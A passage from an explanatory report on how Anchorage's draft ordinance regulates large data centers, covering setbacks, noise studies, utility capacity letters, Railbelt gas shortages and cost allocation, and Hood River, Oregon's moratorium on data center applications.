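A data center with a few dozen employees should have little trouble with the questions about roads. Compatibility is harder to predict. Even if the project met every numerical standard, the commission could still find a long, windowless building too big for the end of a residential street. But commissioners have to connect their reasons to the criteria, so they could not easily defend a refusal based on dislike of AI companies.

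### Walls, trees and distance

The draft requires the company to minimize the building's visual impact and to show how it will do so, using elevations (scale drawings of each side), sketches or a sight-line study. The main entrance must differ from the rest of the front in material, pattern, texture or color, and must project from the wall or be set back from it. The entrance rule costs little to meet and mostly prevents a blank front.

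The equipment rule will cost more. The company must fully enclose its cooling, ventilation and power equipment, including generators, unless the planning director finds from the manufacturer's specifications that this is not mechanically feasible. In that case, a wall or similar barrier is enough. The company must also use a solid wall or a building to hide electrical substations and equipment on the ground, except solar panels, from adjoining lots and streets.

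The exception could cover some of the loudest machines, because many large chillers blow outdoor air across hot coils and would overheat in a sealed room. The company chooses its own equipment, so it has some control over whether the exception applies. Showing that an enclosed system costs more would not be enough, because the draft mentions only mechanical feasibility.

The draft requires L3 screening landscaping where a large data center borders a residential zone, and L2 buffer landscaping, which is lighter, where a small one does. The Municipality of Anchorage requires L3 for heavy manufacturing, such as sawmills and asphalt plants, and L2 for general warehouses. The commission may ask a data center developer for more screening than the draft's minimum.

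If the property is adjacent to homes or other "sound-sensitive" uses, the building and its ancillary equipment must also stand at least 200 feet from them. Along a 600-foot boundary with houses, this would keep the data center off about 2.75 acres. The planning director may waive the setback only for small data centers, and the draft gives no criteria for doing so.

Whether the 30 MW project counts as small depends on which servers it uses. With Nvidia's DGX H100, it would have room for about 2,450 servers, allowing a fifth more power for cooling and other equipment, and would count as large. With the more powerful DGX B200, it would have room for about 1,750 and would count as small. The building would be much the same and give off the same 30 MW of heat in either case, but the director could let it move closer to neighbors' homes only if it used the B200.

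The draft also leaves some doubt about where the setback applies. It does not define a sound-sensitive use, though schools and hospitals are obvious candidates. Since it covers only property "adjacent" to such a use, a company could argue that houses 150 feet away, on the far side of a narrow lot, are not adjacent. Anchorage's 200-foot rule for freight terminals avoids this argument by measuring from any residentially zoned property, with an exception for land across a freeway or the main railroad line.

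A bigger problem is that the sentence after the setback rule says the standards "do not apply to accessory uses". The draft's definition lists power generation and storage among a data center's accessory uses. Read literally, the sentence would exempt generators, even though a few lines earlier the draft requires the company to enclose them. The municipality could reply that the specific rule on generators should override the general exemption, and it would probably be right. The parallel standards for land still under the old version of Title 21 don't include the sentence, which suggests it was a drafting mistake. If the adopted ordinance still includes it, the Assembly should remove it.

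### What goes in the application

The draft lists these documents for a data center, on top of the usual conditional use application:

| Document | When the company needs it | What it must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Noise study | Always | Compliance with municipal noise limits, including at peak operation |
| Electric utility's statement | If the project draws power from the grid | Enough system capacity for peak demand |
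| Water utility's statement | If it connects to public water | Enough water, at adequate pressure, for daily demand at peak operation |
| Wastewater utility's statement | If it discharges to public sewers | Enough sewer capacity, and reliable information from the applicant about the discharge |
| Proof of compliance with state environmental rules | If it has its own water and wastewater system | All applicable state requirements |
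| Fire protection evidence | Always | Adequate detection and suppression, including for on-site power and storage |
| Power and mitigation plans | Always | On-site generation, water recycling, waste heat, treatment of contaminants and other measures |

### The noise study

The noise study must show that the data center will stay within the limits in section 15.70.080A of the municipal code, part of Anchorage's general noise rules. The draft sets no decibel figures of its own, so the current limits in that section apply. The company's consultant must account for where each sound source is, which way it points, and how buildings and hills block the sound.

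If the company plans to build in phases, the study must cover both the proposed phase and the final buildout. Doubling the number of equally loud chillers raises the noise level by about 3 decibels, so a project that passes with ten chillers might fail when the finished campus has twenty. Studying both at the start also makes it harder for the company to win approval for a quiet first phase and then treat the rest as a formality.

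The study is a prediction, and the draft does not require anyone to measure the noise after the data center opens or require the study's author to be independent. But the Municipality of Anchorage's code requires light manufacturers in the general business zone to get an engineer's or architect's certification and to maintain any noise controls in their permits. The commission could make both requirements conditions of a data center's permit, which would be sensible.

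Two other gaps in the draft matter to people living nearby. It does not say whether "peak operation" includes backup generators, which may run for hours in an outage and for shorter periods in routine tests. Most noise limits also use a decibel scale that gives less weight to low-pitched sound, so a steady hum can comply and still keep someone awake. Neighbors could complain under the general noise rules once the data center was running, but they would have little basis for a complaint if the hum was within the limits.

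### The utility letters and who pays for upgrades

For a 30 MW project, the electric utility would have to state in writing that its system has enough capacity for all 30 MW at peak. The draft does not define "system capacity", which could mean local wires, power plants or fuel. The letter would not have to address electricity rates. It reflects the utility's position when the utility signs, and the draft does not require the utility to reserve that capacity until the data center opens.

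The water utility must say whether it can supply enough water at adequate pressure, and the developer must provide any information the utility considers necessary. If the system is inadequate, the utility may state in writing that upgrades would fix the problem. The developer would then build and pay for them, and their construction "shall be a condition on the land use permit". The wastewater utility has the same option for sewers.

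If the 30 MW project needed a larger water main, the utility would describe the main in its letter, and the commission would make building it a condition of approval. Other customers would not pay for it. Must Read Alaska reported that Assembly members cited the city's marijuana rules as a precedent, since they also require applicants to show that utility capacity exists or pay for upgrades.

The draft sets no deadline for the work. If the commission also left out a date, the company could argue that it may open the data center first and replace the main later. The commission could prevent this by requiring the new main to be in service before the servers start. The clause also covers only construction, so it leaves open who would pay to maintain the main and what would happen to it if the company left after five years.

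The electricity clause has no such option for a utility that could serve the project after building a new substation. It asks for a statement that "there is sufficient system capacity". In *Clarifying the Land Use Review Process for Data Centers* (Brawley and Volland, 2026), the sponsors described the power and water statements as confirming that existing capacity could serve a project, which fits the electricity clause but is stricter than the draft's water clause. Davis Wright Tremaine summarized the adopted version more broadly, writing that the municipality may require upgrades wherever capacity is lacking. If the Assembly did not change the wording, an electric utility could probably still write a letter conditional on a signed contract for the new equipment, but the commission would have to decide whether that was enough.

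### When the wastewater utility expects harm

The wastewater utility has more influence over the outcome than any other outside body. Besides the size of the pipes, its letter covers whether the discharge can comply with the federal Clean Water Act, the municipality's utility code and other laws, and the company must give the utility enough reliable information to judge that.

Water that evaporates in a cooling system leaves its minerals behind, and operators often add chemicals to prevent corrosion and microbial growth. They periodically drain some of this concentrated water, which may also be warm. Sewage treatment often relies on bacteria, so a large discharge of the wrong chemicals can damage the treatment process as well as pass through it.

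Even if the sewer has room for the flow, the draft lets the utility state that the discharge is likely to cause "significant adverse impacts on the public sewer system or human health". The commission must then presume that the project fails criterion D.7, on mitigating significant adverse impacts, unless the company rebuts the presumption with clear and convincing evidence.

Clear and convincing evidence must show that a claim is highly probable, though it need not remove all reasonable doubt. This is a higher standard than in an ordinary civil dispute, where a party usually wins by showing that its account is more likely true than not. If the company's engineer and the utility's engineer disagreed and both seemed credible, the company would lose on this point. It would have a better chance if it brought test results from a similar data center or redesigned the cooling system to discharge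 far less.

The higher standard seems justified for sewers, provided that the utility explains its finding in enough detail for the company to respond. The utility knows its own treatment plant better than seven or nine appointed residents could, and if it is wrong about the risk, its customers may have to pay for the repairs. A developer could fairly object that this gives utility staff something close to a veto before the data center has discharged anything. But the utility has to find that significant harm is likely, which takes more than a suspicion, and the company can answer at a public hearing.

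The presumption does not cover harm to fish or streams unless the discharge also threatens the sewer system or human health. It also does not help a neighbor who expects the chillers to be too loud, because no agency has a similar power over the noise study.

As written, the draft may give the electric utility an even simpler way to stop a project. If the utility will not state in writing that capacity is sufficient, the application will lack a required document, and the draft gives the company no way to overcome the refusal with evidence.

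### Fire protection, generators and waste heat

The requirements for fire protection and on-site power are less precise. The company must provide evidence of "adequate" fire detection and suppression, including for generators and batteries. The draft does not specify a technical standard or require a letter from the fire department, although building and fire codes would still apply. Large battery rooms need particular care because lithium-ion batteries can reignite after a fire seems to be out.

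The company must also document any power it expects to generate on site, the energy source, and whether it could return surplus power to the grid. The same document covers water recycling, reuse of waste heat, treatment of contaminants, and other ways to reduce the project's effects on the community.

Heat reuse could be worthwhile in Anchorage, where a nearby greenhouse or public building might use some of the project's 30 MW of heat in winter. But the draft requires a company only to document the water recycling and heat reuse it anticipates, so a company with no such plans could apparently comply by saying so in a sentence. The commission could press for more under criterion D.7 if the discarded heat or water caused a significant impact, but it would have a weaker case if the only complaint was waste.

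### Does the ordinance require "environmental disclosure"?

According to the summary line of Urbach's article, the ordinance adopts "environmental disclosure requirements", but the only disclosures described in the article are about water and energy capacity. The phrase is fair if disclosure means giving officials estimates before they decide. Residents could also examine those estimates when the application went to a hearing, which is an improvement on a by-right permit that might have been issued without a hearing.

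The Anchorage draft requires no public reporting once a data center is running, whether of water use, electricity use, generator hours or emissions. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the adopted ordinance doesn't list any such requirement either. Companies in other industries often disclose what they used or emitted over a year.

The draft also doesn't cap greenhouse gases or other air pollution, and it limits water use only to what the utility says it can supply. State and federal permits may separately limit pollution from large generators. If the 30 MW project promised to recycle most of its water and later stopped, residents would not learn this from any report the ordinance requires.

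A fuller rule might require developers to answer questions like those in the Alaska Center's *Data Centers Whitepaper* (2026), which asks how often water will be tested and how often the results will go to local governments and communities. Senate Bill 250, the state bill that died in a House committee, would have partly met this need. As amended, it would have required data centers to send the municipality a monthly plan covering their water use, their wastewater discharge and how they complied with water quality requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

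Anchorage's code imposes stronger continuing duties on some other businesses. If a junkyard fails to prevent contamination of the domestic water supply, the municipality has cause to rescind its conditional use and have the yard removed at the landowner's expense. The data center standards have no comparable clause. The commission could fill part of the gap by requiring annual water and noise reports as a condition of each permit, but residents would have to raise the idea at every hearing, and reporting duties might differ from one data center to the next.

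### Approval, refusal and appeal

If the commission approves the 30 MW project, it will probably attach a long list of conditions. These might include a new water main, extra trees along the residential boundary, and limits on when the company may test its generators. To expand later beyond what the commission approved, the company would probably have to amend the permit, for which Title 21 has a separate procedure.

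Either side might appeal. The 2024 edition of Title 21 allows appeals to a Board of Adjustment, which reviews land-use decisions, and judicial review. It has a separate route for appealing the planning director's decisions, which might apply if neighbors wanted to challenge a setback waiver. The Assembly revised the fees and process for appeals in April 2025, according to the Municipality of Anchorage's *Title 21 & Land Use Updates Page* (2025), so anyone planning an appeal should get the current deadline from the municipal clerk.

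Appeals of this kind usually rely on the evidence from the original hearing. A neighbor who doubts the noise study should bring a competing calculation to the commission, since it may be too late to introduce one afterward. The same goes for a company that wants to rebut the wastewater utility.

### The study the Assembly requested

The Assembly expected to revise these standards. It asked the Planning Department for a study that could recommend overlay districts (mapped areas with extra rules), special land-use permits or revised standards. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that the adopted ordinance also directs the department to develop criteria for other energy-intensive uses.

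As of early December 2026, more than eight months after the vote, the department does not appear to have published its report. It may be working on the report, and the delay has done no obvious harm so far because no application is pending.

Some places the planners could study have rules that address gaps in Anchorage's draft. The memorandum attached to the Assembly's draft notes that Prince William County, Virginia, applies noise limits around the clock and that Chandler, Arizona, restricts generator use. The planners could also recommend requiring yearly reports on water and power use and replacing the server count with a size threshold in megawatts. These changes would be easier to make before a company buys land and designs a building around the current text.

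## Could Anchorage's power system serve a large data center, and who would pay?

Anchorage's utilities probably have enough generators to run a 20 MW data center, the smallest that the ordinance covers, but they may not have enough gas. Most of the city's electricity comes from gas produced in and around Cook Inlet, and output there has fallen below what the region uses. The effect on other customers would depend mainly on the price of replacement fuel and who paid for it. The city cannot use zoning to decide who pays, and the state bill that would have decided it died in May 2026.

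### Generators, wires and the size of the load

The Railbelt grid has no connection to Canada or the rest of the United States, so its utilities cannot buy power from outside in a shortage. Chugach Electric Association, a customer-owned cooperative, serves most of Anchorage. Matanuska Electric Association (MEA) serves the municipality's northern communities and the neighboring borough. Demand on the whole grid peaks at about 750 MW, according to the Alaska Center.

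Chugach had 824 MW of generating capacity at the end of 2024, The Business Download reported. It sold 2,265 gigawatt-hours (GWh) that year, or about 260 MW on average, according to State of Alaska figures. Demand is well above average on a cold evening, and a utility has to keep some units in reserve. But Chugach has more capacity than the entire Railbelt needs at its peak, so it should be able to supply another 20 MW.

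Delivering the power could be harder. Chugach Electric's slides for state legislators describe a 90-mile line from midtown Anchorage toward the Kenai Peninsula that dates from 1962. The utility has been rebuilding it in sections since 2012 and expects to finish in 2032. A data center might need little new equipment if it is near a strong substation, but it could wait years if it is at the end of a weak line.

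A data center with a peak load of 20 MW would use at most about 175 GWh a year (20 MW multiplied by 8,760 hours), since facilities usually average somewhat less than their peak. Chugach and MEA sold 655 GWh to homes in Anchorage in 2025, according to the Regulatory Commission of Alaska's *Notice of Proposed Revision to Power Cost Equalization Base Amount* (2026). The data center would use up to 27% as much electricity as all the city's homes, or as much as about 27,000 Anchorage households. The same amount would supply about 17,000 average American homes, because most Anchorage homes heat with gas and use less electricity than the national average.

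| Constant load | Electricity per year | Compared with Chugach's 2024 retail sales (1,886 GWh) | Compared with all Anchorage homes in 2025 | Gas needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 175 GWh | 9% | 27% | 1.3 billion cubic feet |
| 100 MW | 876 GWh | 46% | 134% | 6.6 billion cubic feet |
| 300 MW | 2,628 GWh | 139% | 401% | 20 billion cubic feet |

The gas column assumes an efficient modern plant that burns about 7,500 cubic feet per megawatt-hour. Older units would burn more.

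At the February work session, one of the ordinance's sponsors said a single building could use as much electricity as 100,000 households, and that Anchorage was roughly that size, according to Citizen Portal. That is right if she meant households, since the city has nearly 290,000 people. The 100,000-household figure came from the Pew Research Center, which the sponsors quoted on their slides for the Anchorage Assembly, and it describes a typical AI-focused hyperscale center.

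If anything, the comparison understates the load, because Pew counted average American households. At around 10,500 kilowatt-hours each, 100,000 of them use about 1,050 GWh a year, or a constant 120 MW. That is 1.6 times what all the homes in Anchorage combined use. But a data center with that load would be six times the size of the smallest one the ordinance covers, so the comparison would be a poor guide to a 20 or 30 MW proposal.

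### The gas shortage

Cook Inlet wells produced about 61 billion cubic feet (Bcf) of gas in 2025, down from 79 Bcf in 2016, while demand is still 65 to 70 Bcf a year, according to Alaska News' *Southcentral is 3 Bcf short this winter* (2026). Stored gas covers the difference for now. At a legislative hearing in September 2026, Hilcorp, the main producer, forecast that the region would not have enough stored gas to get through the winter of 2029.

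Enstar, the utility that pipes gas to homes, told legislators it was already 3 Bcf short for the current winter. In July the state's utility regulators had turned down its request to expand storage because they were unsure when the region would need the extra capacity, White (2026) reported in *Natural gas supplies ‘not looking good’ for Southcentral Alaska this winter*. In August MEA warned that rolling blackouts were possible in the worst case, according to the Mat-Su Sentinel's *MEA says Rolling Blackouts Possible under Worst-Case Winter Gas Shortage* (2026). In October Enstar asked the regulators to approve a deal to borrow 1.2 Bcf from MEA and return it by 2028, according to Alaska News' *ENSTAR asks regulators to fast-track a deal to borrow MEA's gas* (2026).

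A 20 MW data center would need about 1.3 billion cubic feet (Bcf) of natural gas a year, slightly more than Enstar is trying to borrow. That demand would be minor in most of the country, but in Southcentral Alaska this winter it would compete with home heating.

Chugach is in a better position than Enstar for the next two years. Its contract with Hilcorp runs through March 2028, and its chief executive, Arthur Miller, told legislators that banked gas would last into early 2029. After that it will depend on imports. In early December 2026 Chugach signed a 10-year agreement to bring in liquefied natural gas (LNG) through a terminal on the Kenai Peninsula, according to LNG Industry's *Harvest Midstream signs Kenai LNG terminal services agreement with Chugach Electric* (2026). The terminal's owner, Harvest Midstream, expects to start commissioning it with gas in early 2029, which leaves almost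 no margin for delay.

A data center proposed today would probably not open before 2028, about when Chugach's fuel contract ends. In its letter for the zoning permit, Chugach could probably confirm that it has enough generating capacity, but not that it will have enough fuel.

### How one customer changes everyone else's bill

An electric bill covers fuel costs and fixed costs. Fuel costs rise with the amount of electricity a utility produces, while fixed costs, such as line crews, billing and debt on power plants, stay about the same regardless of sales. A new customer that pays more than the extra cost of serving it helps cover the fixed costs, so everyone else can pay a little less.

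The best argument for a data center on the Railbelt, where electricity sales have been weak, is that it could help cover utilities' fixed costs. If a 20 MW facility paid for its own fuel and equipment, plus 2 cents per kilowatt-hour toward Chugach's fixed costs, the extra 2 cents would bring in $3.5 million a year. Dividing that among Chugach's existing retail customers by use would save a typical Anchorage household, which uses about 6,500 kilowatt-hours a year, around $12 annually.

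Extra fuel costs could easily exceed that saving. Regulators set the price of gas from Chugach's own share of the Beluga River field at $7.74 per thousand cubic feet from October 2026, according to Alaska News' *Regulators cut Chugach's Beluga River gas price* (2026). Miller told legislators that short-term substitutes, including diesel, would cost from $29 to more than $60 for the same amount of energy. If the data center's demand forced Chugach to buy substitutes at $29 for a year, and the utility averaged the cost over all its customers, they would share about $28 million in extra fuel costs, and the same household would pay roughly $90 more.

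These are illustrations, since Chugach also buys gas at other prices and would not burn diesel all year if it could avoid it. But the possible loss is several times the possible gain, so the contract's terms matter much more than whether data centers generally help or hurt ratepayers.

Once LNG imports begin, a steady customer would help cover the import terminal's large fixed costs. Chugach Electric estimated that imports would raise bills by about 10%. A data center that committed to buying power for the full 10 years of the terminal agreement might reduce that increase somewhat.

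New equipment carries a different risk. If Chugach borrowed money to build a substation and a power plant for a 100 MW campus, and the campus closed after five years, the remaining customers would still owe the debt. The Alaska Center raised this problem, known as stranded assets, using Georgia as its example. The problem would be worse in Anchorage because a campus of that size would account for almost a third of Chugach's retail sales. MEA, which is smaller still, sold 788 GWh in 2024, less than the campus would use.

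In MEA's home borough, Matanuska-Susitna, supporters of a plan for a data center on borough land made the opposite argument. They told the assembly that a proposed energy project needed a large anchor customer to secure funding. One member, Bowles, switched his vote and called the data center "just a potential concept" that might lower energy costs for residents, Alaska Public Media reported. The arrangement could work if the customer signs a long contract before construction starts. The mayor said she issued her veto because the borough had not fully vetted the company that would represent it.

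### Why zoning cannot set the rates

When Anchorage regulates land use, it can consider whether a building suits its site, including whether the wires and pipes can support it. Electricity rates go through a separate process, in which utilities propose them and the Regulatory Commission of Alaska approves them. Under state law, the commission's orders prevail over a conflicting city ordinance.

The planning commission could therefore refuse a data center that lacked the electric utility's letter, but it could not make the data center pay for its own fuel or post a deposit against a new power plant. It also could not promise residents that their bills would stay the same.

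State law already gives residents some protection by requiring utility rates to be just and reasonable. Regulators could therefore make a data center pay the costs it creates when they review its contract or the next rate case. But they would decide case by case, and other customers would have to argue over each cost.

### Senate Bill 250

Senator Löki Tobin introduced a bill to settle in advance who would pay. The February version of the Alaska Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 250* (2026) would bar a utility from charging other customers for any cost it would not have incurred "but for" serving a data center. The utility and the data center would have to sign a contract, and the regulators would have to approve it.

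The contract had to assign to the data center:

- equipment built mainly for it, plus a share of anything it used jointly with others
- its own fuel costs, through a separate adjustment, so that it could not raise the fuel charge on other customers' bills

The second item, a separate fuel adjustment for the data center, addresses the $90 problem above. If the data center's demand made the utility buy gas at $29, the data center would pay that price.

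The February text also prohibited any contract that would increase "the risk of inadequate fuel supplies" for any public utility in the state. A strict reading would have blocked most gas-fired service to a data center until LNG arrived, because Enstar is short of gas and any new demand on Cook Inlet worsens the shortage. A developer could have avoided this by bringing new supply, such as a wind farm or its own LNG cargoes. Davis Wright Tremaine described safeguards for fuel supplies in the bill that passed the Senate, so some version of the clause survived.

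The bill would also have given cities more bargaining power than Anchorage's ordinance does. Under the February text, regulators could not approve a power contract until the data center had signed a community benefit agreement with the municipality. The agreement could cover local hiring, emergency services and reuse of waste heat. If construction began without one, the municipality could sue to stop it. The text had no procedure for breaking a deadlock, so a city that refused to sign could apparently have stopped a project that its zoning allowed.

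In April a Senate committee amended SB 250 to make a data center guarantee a utility's investment if serving it required more than $1 million. Such guarantees are the usual remedy for stranded assets. A utility had asked for the guarantee, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee adopts committee substitute for SB 250, moves bill from committee* (2026), an AI-written summary. The committee also added the monthly water plan, and a legislative aide said its language followed Anchorage's ordinance.

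The same amendment lowered the bill's electricity threshold from 20 MW to 15 MW, on the advice of the Alaska Center for Energy and Power, a university research group. A 19 MW building could then have fallen outside Anchorage's definition of a data center but still needed a state-approved power contract. The February text also added together sites under common corporate control, which would have covered sister companies that Anchorage's draft might not cover.

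One objection to strict terms is that they could persuade a company to generate its own power. The company would then contribute nothing to the utility's fixed costs, and if it burned Cook Inlet gas, it would still deplete the same supply. The bill governed contracts with utilities, so a company that bought gas directly from a producer might have avoided its requirements. That is a gap in the bill, but a company willing to build its own power plant could do so without the bill.

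In May the Senate Labor and Commerce Committee sent the bill on with one member recommending passage and three making no recommendation, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act relating to data centers* (2026). The Senate passed it on May 16, days before the end of the session, and it died in the House Community and Regional Affairs Committee. Because the two-year legislature ended its work that spring, supporters will need to introduce a new bill in 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine expected them to try.

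House Bill 259, the source of Anchorage's 20 MW threshold, made less progress. Representative Donna Mears introduced it in January. It covers "large energy use facilities" of any kind and has nearly the same rule on costs. In her sponsor statement, *House Bill 259 Large Energy Use Facilities* (Alaska Legislature), she presented the bill as a way to attract projects, because new tidal, wind and geothermal plants need buyers and the Railbelt uses less than a gigawatt. The House energy committee heard the bill twice and took no action after February 3, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act relating to large energy use facilities* (2026).

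Other states have gone further. About a third of the data center energy bills states enacted in the current two-year cycle protect other ratepayers, by MultiState's count. Oregon's 2025 POWER Act created a separate class for customers above 20 MW and requires them to sign 10-year contracts with minimum purchases, according to the Alaska Center.

### Does anyone want to build in Anchorage?

No company had publicly proposed a large data center in Anchorage by early December 2026, probably mainly because of the price of power. The utilities in Brubaker & Associates' *January 2026 Survey of Electricity Cost for an Industrial Customer* (2026) charged a 50 MW industrial customer an average of about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. In Anchorage, the gas to generate a kilowatt-hour would cost almost 6 cents at the Beluga River price, before any charge for plants, wires or staff. Chugach's 2024 revenue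 averaged about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour sold. A large customer would pay less than that, but its rate seems unlikely to get close to 7 cents.

Cold air lowers a data center's electric bill less than advocates of cold sites suggest. If cooling and other equipment add a fifth to the power the servers use, eliminating all of that extra power would cut the bill by a sixth. But paying 10 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 7 would raise it by more than 40%.

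Alaska has a better case for data centers than cheap cooling. The chips in an AI data center cost far more than the electricity they use, so some companies will pay extra for power if they can get it sooner. Davis Wright Tremaine also saw an advantage for companies that arrive early, since they could plan their buildings alongside new power plants and lines. Training an AI model does not require the quick responses that a website does, so the distance to customers matters less. But Anchorage cannot supply a lot of power quickly while its utilities are looking for gas.

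Alaska's fiber-optic links may improve. In April 2026 the Alaska telecommunications company GCI announced plans to buy Quintillion, which runs an undersea network along the state's coast. Quintillion is also developing a cable between Japan and Washington State by way of Alaska, and a 933-mile route from Nome to Homer. Davis Wright Tremaine listed these as signs of investment, but none of them gives a data center in Anchorage a working second route today.

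All of this supports Brawley's view that a hyperscale center was unlikely. A facility of 5 to 20 MW for Alaskan customers, such as hospitals, oil companies or the military, seems more plausible, since some of them may be willing to pay more to keep their data in the state. Most facilities of that size would fall below the ordinance's threshold.

The projects that have gone ahead in Alaska are very small and close to their power source. Greensparc's center at the Cordova hydroelectric plant needs no Cook Inlet gas. The company's other project, in Wrangell, was still in permitting or development in February, when the Anchorage Assembly's draft listed both towns as having small facilities under way.

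Stak Energy's proposed North Slope campus could need between 1 and 3 gigawatts, or up to four times the Railbelt's peak, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It would generate all of its own power from North Slope gas, which has no pipeline to southern markets, so it would not compete with Anchorage for fuel or affect the city's bills. The stated cost of $500 million probably covers only a first phase, since a 1-gigawatt gas plant alone would normally cost more than that. The state opened a public review of the proposed land lease in May, but as of June Stak had no final approvals and had not announced any financing.

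## What did Hood River decide, and why?

Hood River, a city of about 8,000 people on the Columbia River, began discussing data centers a few weeks after Anchorage passed its ordinance. Like Anchorage, it had a gap in its code and no pending applications, but its council passed a resolution that stopped applications until the end of 2026 instead of writing rules about noise, water or distance from homes. By mid-November, the council had renewed the pause.

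### Two votes in April

Councilor Doug Stepina asked the council to consider a moratorium at its meeting on April 13, 2026. After a discussion that Columbia Gorge News described as brief, the council voted only to have staff draft a resolution, though the newspaper wrote that the moratorium "ultimately passed". The council unanimously adopted the moratorium on April 27.

Only two weeks passed between the request and the final vote, which matters because Oregon law requires advance notice of a moratorium.

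### The case for a pause

Stepina's best argument was about Hood River's code, which had no provisions for data centers. The council expected to finish rewriting the code by the fall, but Oregon cities generally have to judge an application by the standards in force when the developer files it. An application filed in the summer could therefore have fallen under the old code even after the new one took effect.

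Washington County, Oregon, west of Portland, also has no rules specific to data centers and would have to approve any project that met its existing criteria, according to Daily Tidings' *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now*.

Stepina also raised environmental effects, which the news reports don't specify, but there is a well-known example nearby. Google has run data centers in The Dalles, about 20 miles upriver, since 2006. The Dalles went to court to keep the company's water use secret, then released the figures in 2022. Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water. Cascade Locks, a smaller town in Hood River County, had already had a dispute over a proposed data center.

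His third concern was that developers overstate how many jobs they will bring. A month after the Hood River vote, a developer told La Pine, a smaller city in central Oregon, that a 20 MW data center could bring hundreds of jobs and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment. Residents spoke against the project for hours at a meeting on May 27, and the council voted it down (Baires, 2026, *A small Central Oregon town shoots down data center development*). Stepina's doubts seem fair, because a data center of that size would normally have a few dozen permanent employees at most. The developer's estimate probably included many construction jobs or jobs at other businesses.

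The stronger economic argument for data centers is tax revenue, which none of the reports on Hood River's votes mention. In October 2026 the council in Umatilla, a small city farther up the Columbia with a large Amazon complex, declared an emergency over the money it expected to lose if the state slowed data center construction. City staff described data centers as a source of revenue, but one resident, Mary Cahill, wondered whether the town had come to depend on them too much, according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026). Hood River had no such revenue to lose, so a pause meant giving up only the chance of future revenue.

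Finally, Stepina pointed to the "breakneck speed" of data center construction nationwide, Columbia Gorge News reported. That speed makes it riskier to leave a gap in the code for six months or more, though it is a weak reason on its own for a particular city to act, since most of the construction is in places with more land and power. Developers do approach small Oregon cities, however, as La Pine's experience shows.

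### The case against it

Nobody had applied to build a data center in Hood River. Gorge Radio, a local broadcaster, also reported that no commercial or industrial parcel in the city could fit a standard-size data center, which it said takes up about 40 acres. Councilor Anna Cavaleri called the moratorium "a solution looking for a problem."

She voted for it anyway on April 13. She also spoke at the April 27 meeting, so the unanimous vote that night presumably included hers. The reports don't give her reasons, but a pause that probably won't be needed is still worth having if it does almost no harm, and this one didn't delay anybody's project. It was also a smaller commitment than Anchorage's ordinance, because it would expire unless the council acted again.

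Officials who shared her doubts could also have declined to adopt a moratorium, as Washington County's commissioners did. The commissioners agreed instead to draft a resolution, which they called "a de facto moratorium", acknowledging the public's concerns, and they kept the option of a real one. According to Daily Tidings, two cities in the county made similar decisions, and a developer seemed unlikely to be able to build a large data center in either. But a resolution like this has no effect on a developer who files an application, and the possibility of one was Stepina's main reason for wanting a pause.

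### Is there room for a data center in Hood River?

Stepina had partly conceded the point, saying that the city didn't have much land suitable for data centers, "but that doesn't mean there's no land". Gorge Radio's claim concerned only data centers of a "standard size", and the station gave no source for the 40-acre figure.

Forty acres is a reasonable size for a large campus, but many data centers need much less. Hillsboro, the center of Oregon's technology industry, has 21 data center sites that are built, under construction or awaiting permits. Together they take up 470 acres, according to city figures in Daily Tidings' *Hillsboro Pauses New Data Centers for 120 Days*, or about 22 acres each on average.

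The buildings themselves are smaller still, even in eastern Oregon, where Amazon has built many of its largest complexes. The research firm ECOnorthwest found that data centers east of the Cascades took up 15.7 million square feet, according to OPB's *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026). Morrow and Umatilla, two counties in that region, together have more than 50 data centers, so the average across the region is at most about 314,000 square feet, or 7 acres.

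| Facility | Approximate size | Share of 40 acres |
|---|---|---|
| Average Hillsboro site | 22 acres of land | 56% |
| Average data center east of the Cascades | At most 7 acres of floor space | At most 18% |
| Average colocation center (150,000 square feet) | 3.4 acres of floor space | 9% |
| Smallest modular centers | A few thousand square feet or less | Under 1% |

The table gives land area for Hillsboro but only floor space for the other three rows, and a site also needs room for cooling equipment, generators, parking and perhaps a substation. Even so, an average-sized colocation center could fit on perhaps 10 acres, or fewer with two stories. A developer could also combine neighboring parcels or convert an existing industrial building.

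The lack of a 40-acre parcel is therefore a good reason to expect no hyperscale campus in Hood River, but it doesn't rule out a smaller data center. The reports don't give the number of 5-, 10- or 20-acre parcels in the city, which would be a better measure of the risk. Power and price also matter. A company that wants cheap land for a large project has little reason to choose a small tourist city when it could build farther east.

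The data centers that could fit in Hood River would also do less harm than the ones people worry about most. A 5 MW building with closed-loop cooling would use far less water than Google uses in The Dalles. Noise from its chillers could still bother neighbors if they stood close to homes, as they might have to in a compact city. Noise and setback standards would address this better than a ban, which is a reason to finish the code.

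### What the pause covers

The council asked staff for a halt on accepting, processing, and approving applications. Refusing to accept them is the most important part, because if the city accepted applications and only delayed its decisions, developers could argue that the old code still applied to their projects.

Neither Gorge Radio nor Columbia Gorge News reported how the resolution defines a data center or whether it makes exceptions. The definition matters more in Hood River than it would in a city with large industrial tracts, because Hood River has almost no room for large data centers. If the resolution covers only those, it would probably have little effect, but if it covers every building with servers, it could restrict a hospital or a software company that wants a bigger server room.

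Hillsboro dealt with this by treating servers as an accessory use if they occupy less than 20% of the total floor area and meet other limits, Daily Tidings reported. Under that test, a company with a 40,000-square-foot office could have just under 8,000 square feet of servers. Anchorage's 20 MW threshold would be a poor model for Hood River because it would not cover most of the data centers that could fit there.

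The pause also stops at the city limits, so it doesn't apply in Cascade Locks, which has its own city government. Nor does it apply across the river in Washington State. Skamania County, Washington, had its own moratorium by the start of September 2026 (Walker and Zeigenfuss, *Data center moratorium in Skamania*). Klickitat County, directly opposite Hood River, held a workshop on data centers on September 3 that drew about 150 people. A proposed moratorium failed there despite public support (Rodger Nichols, *Data center moratorium fails during Klickitat County Commissioners meeting despite public support*). A developer who wanted to build in the Columbia Gorge could therefore look across the bridge to Klickitat County, where there is far more open land.

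### The code rewrite

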